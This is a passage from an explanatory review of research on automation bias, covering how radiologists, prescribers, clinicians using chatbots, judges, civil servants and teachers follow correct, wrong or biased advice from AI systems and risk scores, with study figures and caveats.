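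When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% respectively, so even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale, which in practice would tend to cause unnecessary tests.

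The drop from about 80% to 19.8% presumably reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, because both figures come from readings with a suggestion. If inexperienced readers would have scored, say, 60% with no suggestion, the right advice raised their accuracy by 20 points and the wrong advice lowered it by 40. A wrong category also does not always mean a wrong decision about the patient, since two neighbouring categories can lead to the same recommendation. The 19.8% therefore does not mean that these radiologists would miss four cancers in five.

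The researchers invented the AI, so they could choose which suggestions were wrong. The experiment shows that radiologists will follow a wrong category when they believe it came from a computer. It can't show how large the effect would be in routine screening because the error rate was so high, which Sánchez objects to. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers. A real system's errors may also fall on different cases. The old detection program tended to miss the cancers that people also found hard, and if newer systems do the same, readers will be less able to correct those errors than errors planted in ordinary cases.

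A later experiment used eye-tracking to examine omissions. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that with prompts, readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. This supports the idea that readers search less thoroughly with prompts, the first of the two habits that Alberdi and colleagues proposed twenty years earlier, though some readers may also have seen a cancer and dismissed it. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

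Trust may also have less visible effects. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) sometimes changed a category because the AI's output had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they kept their category and changed only their confidence in it, the main reason was trust in the AI, which adds no new evidence from the image.

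### The Swedish trial

These experiments give reason to expect problems when a screening programme adopts AI. The best evidence on whether that happens comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden that assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported reading or standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial worked.

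The AI gave each examination in its group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% as extra-high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

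Radiologists saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until radiologists switched them on, which they were supposed to do only at the end of their own reading. This design kept the marks from influencing their search, but the score could still influence it.

The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the score to create what they call a "beneficial bias", in which readers become less ready to recall women with low scores and more ready to recall those with high ones. A radiologist who knows that cancer is very rare among women with low scores should demand stronger evidence before recalling one of them. The drawback is that when a woman with a low score does have cancer, the radiologist reading her mammogram is more sceptical, and usually no one else reads it.

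*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added a count of interval cancers to the earlier results. These are cancers diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one. If AI-supported reading had caused radiologists to miss many more cancers, this number should have gone up.

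| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the AI found 29% more cancers, with about as many false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers could have been due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than about 18%, which was below the preset limit of 20%.

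The benefit to patients is harder to judge. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer surfaced later. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, and Hernström and colleagues point out that most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. But some may never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary treatment.

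### Why the results do not conflict

Dratsch and colleagues measured how readers perform when the advice is wrong, whereas the Swedish trial measured results across all examinations, in most of which the AI's advice was presumably good. Readers can do worse when the advice is wrong and still do better overall, as the students watching gauges did. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 women have cancer and the AI flags 85 of them. Without AI, readers would find 80% of those 85 and 40% of the other 15, or 74 cancers in all. With AI, they would find 90% of the flagged cancers but only 25% of the others, or about 80 in all. These totals are close to the sensitivities in the trial, yet readers with AI find over a third fewer of the unflagged cancers than they would alone.

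Nobody knows whether something like this happened in Sweden. AI may have led radiologists there to miss some invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists found 31 of these with AI and 40 without it, although they found more of most other types with AI. Chance could easily explain the difference, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that does not support the idea that AI gives lobular cancers lower scores.

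The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whom the AI had flagged as extra-high risk, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. If they had followed the flags more often, false alarms would have risen sharply. This is good evidence against blind obedience to high scores, but weak evidence about omissions, where the danger is that a reader relaxes after seeing a low score.

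The form of the advice may also have mattered. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot and judge it, but a suggested category is hard to check without grading the whole examination again. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI helps more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, and it might also explain some of the difference between the trial and the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The Swedish radiologists were also experienced, as all but two had read screening mammograms for more than five years.

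The trial tested the hidden marks, the second reader for high scores and the consensus meetings together, using one particular AI product, so it cannot separate their effects. Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, added AI in other ways and found only 4–5% more cancers than double reading. Hernström and colleagues think their trial's larger gain may be partly due to how it fitted AI into the work, but the software also differed.

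It is also unclear from the trial what happens as radiologists get used to the system. The AI group had 20% more cancers detected among the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the full trial. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI better, and perhaps came to trust it more as they saw its warnings confirmed. But in the simulator experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who worked with a steadily reliable system missed most of its failures. Both effects could occur in screening, since more trust would help radiologists catch cancers that the AI flags but make them more likely to miss those it doesn't.

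Researchers could test for automation bias directly by mixing cancers that the AI scored low with normal examinations and asking radiologists to read them with and without the scores. If the radiologists found more of these cancers without the scores, the difference would show how much automation bias is missing from the trial's average.

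## Doctors given wrong advice: prescribing alerts, classifiers and chatbots

In other branches of medicine, researchers have run more direct tests, usually by giving people wrong advice on purpose so that they can control the number of mistakes. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, considered recording what general practitioners did when their own prescribing software made a mistake, but abandoned the idea. Little information existed on how often such software was wrong, so Goddard could not work out how many surgeries would have to take part.

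In an earlier systematic review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) searched 13,821 papers from health care and other fields and kept 74. They pooled studies that compared wrong advice with no advice and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who would get 40 of 100 cases wrong without advice would get about 50 wrong with misleading advice. In four papers, people gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

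These percentages have the same weakness as the 7% in the pathology experiment, because few of the health-care studies stated how often the system was wrong. Most of the papers also reported the bias only as an incidental result, and Goddard found very few health-care experiments designed to measure it.

### Prescribing alerts

Prescribing software can warn a doctor that a drug is dangerous for a particular patient, for instance because it interacts with something else the patient takes. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, David Lyell and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of requested drugs contained one mistake so serious that nobody should have prescribed the drug as requested.

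For three patients the software had no alerts, and the students knew this. For three others it gave a correct alert about the dangerous drug. For the remaining three it gave no alert about the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been wrong, and that they should always check the drug reference built into the program. The alerts linked to this reference.

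| Share of cases | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the dangerous drug (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student withheld a safe drug (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Without alerts, the students caught about half of the mistakes. When the software was running but failed to warn them, they caught only 22%, less than half as many. False alerts had an even larger effect. Students seldom left out a safe drug otherwise, but they did so in almost two thirds of cases when the software wrongly warned against it.

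The comparison is a good one because the same students worked under all three conditions and the researchers randomly assigned a kind of alert to each patient. However, the missing alert and the false alert always occurred together. A student who had just removed a safe drug because of the false alert may have thought the patient's problem was solved and stopped looking. The false alert could therefore have caused some of the missed mistakes, and software that only failed to warn might do less harm.

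Correct alerts helped a great deal. If the rates in the table held for any software, alerts would reduce missed mistakes as long as the software caught more than about 41% of mistakes. The rates probably would not hold, since people tend to check more accurate software less, but a system would have to be very poor for doctors to miss more mistakes with it than without alerts.

The students also overrode some correct alerts, giving reasons such as the dose being the patient's usual one. Those who overrode false alerts often said that the drug reference listed no such problem, which suggests that checking the reference helped them catch the error. Lyell and colleagues conclude that the students had trouble telling when the software was wrong, and that some also had trouble telling when it was right.

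Neither interruptions nor more complex cases changed the rate of automation-bias errors in this experiment. But the complex cases may not have been much harder than the simple ones, so the experiment may not show whether harder tasks increase the bias. The complex cases contained 17 pieces of information and eight drugs, compared with six pieces and three drugs in the simple ones, yet students working without alerts missed about as many mistakes in both.

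It is also unclear how far the results apply to practising doctors. More than half of the students rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and few had any training in prescribing software. But Lyell and colleagues report that when Goddard tested general practitioners with simulated prescribing advice, wrong advice led some of them to abandon a correct prescription.

Some evidence also comes from computer errors that arose in patient care and were not planted by researchers. *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the false diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clots, which carry risks of their own. Doctors can misread heart tracings without a computer's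 help, so the label may not have caused all of these errors.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as possible diagnoses. Its advice is harder to check than a drug alert, because clinicians can't look up a particular patient's diagnosis in a reference book and have to go back to the symptoms and the X-ray.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how clinicians cope with a biased classifier. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. In acute respiratory failure, the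 lungs suddenly stop supplying enough oxygen or removing enough carbon dioxide.

Jabbour and colleagues report that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard model that explained its predictions than without AI. With a systematically biased model, they were 11.3 points less accurate than without AI, and explanations did not prevent the loss. On these figures, the loss on one patient assessed with the biased model would cancel the gain on between two and three patients assessed with the standard model.

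A systematic bias is an error that follows a pattern. For example, a model might have learned to associate old age with pneumonia and suggest pneumonia for elderly patients whatever their symptoms. Such errors are worse than random ones in that they affect the same group of patients every time. In principle a clinician could notice the pattern and correct for it, but they would need to see many more patients than the nine in this experiment and learn what was really wrong with them.

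The loss of 11.3 points is a better estimate of the harm from wrong advice than the 19.8% accuracy of inexperienced radiologists who saw wrong mammogram categories, because only the loss is measured against how clinicians did without AI. But it comes from written cases, in which clinicians could not examine the patient again or wait for another test result before deciding.

### Errors from a working model

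Planted errors may differ from the errors that real systems make. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by using a working AI model. They trained it on one collection of breast cancer images and used it on images from other collections as well. The model was very accurate on about half of the 20 test images and made substantial errors on the rest, as real systems often do when images differ from those they were trained on.

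The 28 experts made 560 estimates with the AI's help. In 67 of them, the expert moved to the AI's side of the 25% line after being on the other side when working alone. These experts went from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38 (the 7% reported earlier). Yet the AI's help also reduced the average error of the estimates, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when the experts had as much time as they wanted, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they were short of time.

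Both results can be true because an estimate can move closer to the true value and still end up on the wrong side of the 25% cutoff. Suppose 30% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. An expert who estimates 50% is 20 points too high but correctly places the sample above the cutoff. If the AI predicts 20% and the expert settles on 24%, the error shrinks to 6 points, but the laboratory may now conclude that the sample has too few tumour cells for DNA sequencing. Whether the AI helped depends on whether the laboratory needs the percentage itself or only needs to know if the sample can be sequenced.

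The experts judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues found that errors in wrong reversals were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But each average comes from only 19 estimates, which varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when they were in a hurry. On a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1, they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. This was not obviously a mistake, because hurried experts with the AI made smaller errors on average than unhurried experts without it. A countdown differs from the pressure in a real laboratory, which comes from the number of samples still waiting.

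Experience reduced reliance. The statistical model used by Rosbach and colleagues implies that experts with more than 15 years in the field scored about 0.18 lower on the same scale than those with less than five. Goddard found in the review that people with little experience of a task were usually more prone to automation bias, although in at least one study they also improved the most with the system. Hospitals that remove the system to protect junior doctors from bad advice could therefore be taking it from the people who benefit most.

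Experts who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more. Confidence in the AI may have led them to follow it, or they may have felt surer of their estimates because those estimates now matched the AI's.

### Chatbots

A prescribing alert contains a single claim and a classifier picks from a short list, but a chatbot can give a full argument for a diagnosis. The argument might help a doctor find the weak step, but it might also make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive, because the text can sound more certain than the evidence allows. Sánchez considers it plausible that generative models make automation bias more likely for this reason, but found no study that tested this directly.

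Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors with some knowledge of AI follow a chatbot's mistakes even when they are free to ignore its advice. They ran a randomised trial from Lahore, Pakistan, with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The physicians diagnosed written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. One group received accurate advice throughout, while the other received advice with planted errors in half of the cases.

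The group with accurate advice scored 84.9%, and the group with the planted errors scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the second group must have scored about 62% on those cases, 23 points below the first group's average. The errors could also have lowered scores on other cases through under-reliance, because a physician who noticed one might have stopped trusting the chatbot and then rejected good advice.

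The scores include partial credit, so they differ from the share of patients diagnosed correctly. According to the trial's registration, published by MedPath, a physician's first-choice diagnosis could earn 18 points if it was the most accurate one, 9 if it was a reasonable alternative and none if it was wrong. Some of the lost points may therefore come from physicians who chose a reasonable alternative, which in practice might lead to the same tests.

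The trial cannot show whether training helps, because every participant had it. It does show that these physicians still lost 12 points after 20 hours of training. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points, which would mean the training helped a lot, or they might have lost the same 12. Training might even have made things worse by making physicians more comfortable with the chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to give the same accurate and faulty advice to untrained physicians.

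The trial also didn't measure how physicians performed unaided, unlike the experiments with prescribing alerts and classifiers, so it shows only that physicians do worse with a faulty chatbot than with a good one. Anyone who made sensible use of the advice would do somewhat worse when it was faulty.

The three kinds of tool cannot be ranked by how strongly they bias people, because the experiments measured losses among different groups (students, hospital staff and AI-trained physicians), on different tasks, with different scoring and different shares of wrong advice.

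### Two trials that found no harm

Other trials have given doctors a chatbot's ordinary output, without planting errors. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The patient was a white man for half of the physicians and a black woman for the other half. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment, using any source they liked except a language model. They then received advice from GPT-4 and could change their answers.

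The average score rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the black woman. The gap was about 16 percentage points before the advice and 15 after, so the AI did not create or increase a demographic bias. Physicians did better with the black woman both times, but an earlier study with the same videos had found the opposite. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them.

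The trial is evidence that doctors will change their first answer on a computer's advice. Some of them also questioned the chatbot, for example by asking why it had not recommended a particular heart drug. But the trial gives little reassurance about automation bias. Doctors who change their answers when the advice is good might also do so when it is bad, and the trial could hardly test this without planted errors. It also used only one patient story. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a second look at the questions.

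The second trial took place in two busy hospitals in western China, with real patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist as usual. The chatbot asked about the patient's symptoms and history for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report with suggested tests and up to three possible diagnoses. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Their consultations with patients who had used the chatbot were 28.7% shorter than with those who had not.

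A doctor who is given a diagnosis and has three minutes per patient has a strong incentive to accept it, so Tao and colleagues looked for signs of this in the specialists' notes. They trained a program on a sample of 876 notes to tell those on chatbot patients from the others, and it did no better than chance. The specialists also recorded similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments for both groups. Independent experts rated the chatbot's reports as much more complete and appropriate than the specialists' notes, so if the specialists had been copying the reports wholesale, their notes on chatbot patients should have been noticeably fuller, and they were not.

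This is good evidence that the specialists did not copy the reports, but the trial had made copying difficult. The researchers let specialists read the report only on the patient's phone, so that they could not paste it into their notes. A specialist could still have remembered the suggested diagnosis and written it down in the usual few words. When the chatbot was right, the specialist would often have reached the same diagnosis anyway, so the notes would look the same. A program comparing hundreds of notes would also be unlikely to detect a handful of cases in which a specialist took a wrong diagnosis from the chatbot.

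The chatbot's diagnoses matched the specialists' in 66.7% of the sampled cases. Most of the remaining notes were blank, and where a specialist had written down a diagnosis, it matched the chatbot's more than 90% of the time. Agreement alone does not show that the specialists followed the chatbot, and the trial had no independent record of the correct diagnoses. But 63 of the 72 specialists who said the chatbot was useful for their decisions named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features, so many of them were probably taking those diagnoses into account.

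## Biased recommendations in treatment, courts and schools

The hospital clinicians who worked with a biased classifier saw only nine patients each, so their results do not show the effects of longer use. People may copy such a system's mistakes while it advises them and keep making them after they stop using it. They can also add their own bias by following advice more readily about some groups of people than about others, so even a fair system can lead to unfair decisions.

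### Errors that outlast the system

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used an invented disease to test whether people copy an AI's errors and keep making them without it. Participants looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells and judged each sample positive or negative according to which colour was in the majority. Some of them also saw recommendations from a fictitious AI, which were correct for every sample except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always misclassified. Participants without the AI misjudged only about one in 16 of these samples.

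In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples, ten of which had the 40/60 split. Students with the AI got an average of 2.2 of those ten wrong, compared with 0.7 for students without it. Two further experiments, with 396 online participants in total, tested the effect of adding or removing the AI partway through.

| Share of 40/60 samples misjudged | First phase | Second phase |
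|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI first, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI first, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI first, then AI | 7% | 37% |

After the AI was removed, participants still made about half as many errors in one experiment and nearly as many in the other. Vicente and Matute had expected people who first did the task alone to resist the bad advice, but these participants made as many errors with the AI as those who had used it from the start. In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected errors in the AI's advice, but noticing them was not enough to prevent mistakes.

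Participants may have learned a new rule from the AI about where positive ends and negative begins. The researchers had included some samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never classified. People who had worked with the AI put more of these in the category that matched its error (3.7 out of five, compared with 2.7 among people who had not yet used it), which supports this explanation. Participants may instead have needed time to start looking carefully again after relying on the AI, but then their errors should have faded as they worked alone, and in the third experiment they did not.

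The second phase immediately followed the first, so the experiments do not show how long the errors last. The participants had also learned the correct rule only minutes earlier, and a radiologist with years of practice would presumably hold on to a learned rule more firmly. A later paper from this line of research, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. This suggests that professionals can also come to make decisions the way a system does, although a case study cannot easily rule out other causes.

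### How a small bias grows

A system often gets its bias from people. Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) traced a bias from people to a program and back to people. The researchers showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on these responses gave the answer "sad" 65% of the time.

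The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the training answers contain little information about the faces, a program can improve its score by giving the more common answer more often. In an extreme test, the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", and it called every set sad.

Next, 50 new people judged 300 sets. For each set they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could then change their own. Glickman and Sharot focused mainly on the first answers, which people gave before seeing the program's answer for that set. Working alone, these people had answered "sad" 50% of the time. With the program, their first answers were "sad" 56% of the time on average and 61% in the last of six blocks, so they had learned the bias rather than just copying individual answers.

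Other groups saw answers from people, and some groups received false information about where the answers came from.

| Answers shown | Described as | Participants changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| The program's | Another person's | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| Other people's | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
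| Other people's | Another person's | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

People changed their answers two to three times as often when they believed the disagreeing answer came from an AI. What they learned over time depended less on how the source was described than on how biased its answers were.

The same kind of learning can also help. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, and working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Another algorithm overstated the figure by about 25 points, and after 30 rounds with it people's own estimates had drifted up by 2 points. In a longer follow-up they drifted by 5. The two algorithms had the same measured influence, but participants thought the biased one had influenced them less, which makes its effect hard for them to correct.

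In both of these tasks, people kept seeing the algorithm's answers between their own. A third experiment, with 100 participants, measured judgements after people had stopped seeing the AI's output. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. When asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, participants chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. In a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28% to 27%. Some participants may have guessed what the experiment was about, and nobody tested whether the change lasted beyond the session.

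### Physicians who could see the outcomes

The participants in these experiments could check the AI against little more than what they saw themselves. Doctors also learn whether their patients recover, which should reveal when a system is wrong about them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 people who had told a recruitment platform that they worked as physicians.

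Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new, unproven drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as "lowly sensitive". After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered either way.

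Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Lowly sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
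| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the classification would have harmed real patients. Physicians left about 13 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, compared with about three of the others. At these recovery rates, that means roughly five fewer recoveries in a group of 30.

The physicians' own choices also made the classification look right. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the rest. Anyone who only counted recoveries in each group would have concluded that the AI was right. The right comparison was between the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate. But this mistake cannot explain the second experiment, in which 70% of both groups recovered whatever the physicians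 did and the gap between the two ratings was just as wide.

The physicians might have rated the useless drug well above zero even without the AI's classification, because people tend to overrate an ineffective treatment when most patients get better anyway. Only the gap of about 20 points between the groups clearly comes from the labels. The experiments also had no group that saw the same labels from a human colleague, so they do not show that physicians deferred because the source was an AI. In the first experiment, physicians with a better opinion of AI did not follow the classification more than others did.

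Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deference could have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and doctors learn to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of the early decisions but a weaker one of the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. An earlier version of the experiments, run with ordinary internet users, had produced the same pattern, so medical training seems to have offered little protection.

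### Risk scores in court

In all of these experiments the system was wrong. Advice can also lead to biased decisions when people follow it selectively, which researchers have studied mostly in American courts. Before a trial, a judge decides whether to release the defendant. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime.

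One argument for the scores is that judges are biased without them. Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023), in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, estimated wrongful detention rates of 39.7% for white defendants and 51.4% for black defendants. They also found that the risk score they studied missed a larger share of the true risks in one racial group than in the other. Both results depend on a statistical model, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

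In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen tested how people combine a risk score with their own judgment. They paid online participants for accurate predictions about real defendants and showed some of them the score. Those participants predicted less accurately than the score alone. They also responded to the score differently depending on the defendant's race, and it raised their predictions of risk for black defendants relative to white ones. A well-calibrated score could therefore still widen the gap between the two groups.

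*Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) contrasts this result with an online study by Dressel and Farid, in which race did not affect people's predictions of reoffending. The two results are compatible, because people can judge defendants without racial bias on their own and still use a score differently depending on the defendant's race.

A risk score may also change how much weight people give to risk. A judge deciding on pretrial release has to weigh risk against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, ran a larger experiment with 2,140 lay people. Those who saw a score gave more weight to differences in risk when they decided whom to detain, which slightly increased the racial disparity in detention. In a similar task about government loans,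 people who saw a score were more cautious and approved less aid. Both effects can occur even when the score is accurate, because people can give it too much weight relative to other considerations.

### What judges do with the scores

Judges have more experience than online participants, and their decisions have consequences. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. This resembles the uneven use in the online experiment, although the judges may have known things about the defendants that were not in the records.

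In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. This is the most direct test of whether scores change court decisions, but it covers only one county and one score. The average effect could also be small because the score made the judge stricter in some cases and more lenient in others.

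*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk score for sentencing. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the score, and several called it useless. The sentencing commission had weakened the tool after years of public opposition, and the information often did not reach judges in a form they could use. These problems seem to have mattered more than a general distrust of machines. Ignoring a score is under-reliance only if the score would have improved the decision, which the interviews could not establish.

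A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a natural test of automation bias. Child-protection workers there used a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and for a time the software displayed some scores wrongly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The workers could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records, whereas the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had only the recoveries to go on.

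### Selective adherence among civil servants

The Kentucky findings could reflect selective adherence, in which people follow advice that matches their prior beliefs or stereotypes and ignore advice that doesn't. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested selective adherence and automation bias separately in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022).

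In three experiments on automation bias, participants saw a prediction along with other information that gave reason to doubt it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first experiment had 605 participants, the second had 904, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. In all three, people who thought the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who thought it came from an expert.

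Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to a machine than to an expert. Their experiments are good evidence that these participants gave no extra weight to advice described as an algorithm's, but they do not show that the participants checked the advice properly. If participants deferred too much to both sources, the comparison would show no difference, yet following the algorithm would still be automation bias.

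The second experiment did find selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This suggests that people were already prejudiced and used whatever advice supported their prejudice. An office that replaced the algorithm with a human adviser would have the same problem.

The civil servants did not show this pattern. Shortly before the third experiment, the Dutch public learned that the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials might also have been less prone to selective adherence all along, or might have known which answer would look acceptable in a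 survey. A comparison with officials tested before the scandal would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

### Teachers reviewing a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, also compared identical advice from a human and an AI, but they found a difference between the two. They asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a pupil's work marked 5 out of 10. Half read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI had. A checklist showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh. Others saw work with only one correct answer, which deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient.

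The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the correct one. Goulas and colleagues call this distance the "grading fairness gap", but a teacher who marked every pupil two points too low would have a gap of two without favouring anyone. The experiment did not compare groups of pupils, although news reports called the distance an "equity gap", which suggests a difference between groups. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) registered a separate trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, to measure whether teachers mark identical work differently depending on the pupil's name.

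When the original mark was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI had given it ended up 1.58 points from the correct mark, compared with 1.38 points for those who thought a colleague had, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for teachers' backgrounds and where they worked, the researchers put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, the figure they report in their summary. When the original mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

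The AI label matters less here than the wrong mark itself. The original mark of 5 was three points too low, and teachers in both groups were still about 1.5 points off after reviewing it. Anchoring would explain this, since teachers saw the 5 before choosing their own mark. Some may also have disagreed that four correct answers out of five must earn exactly 8. No group marked the work without seeing the 5, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

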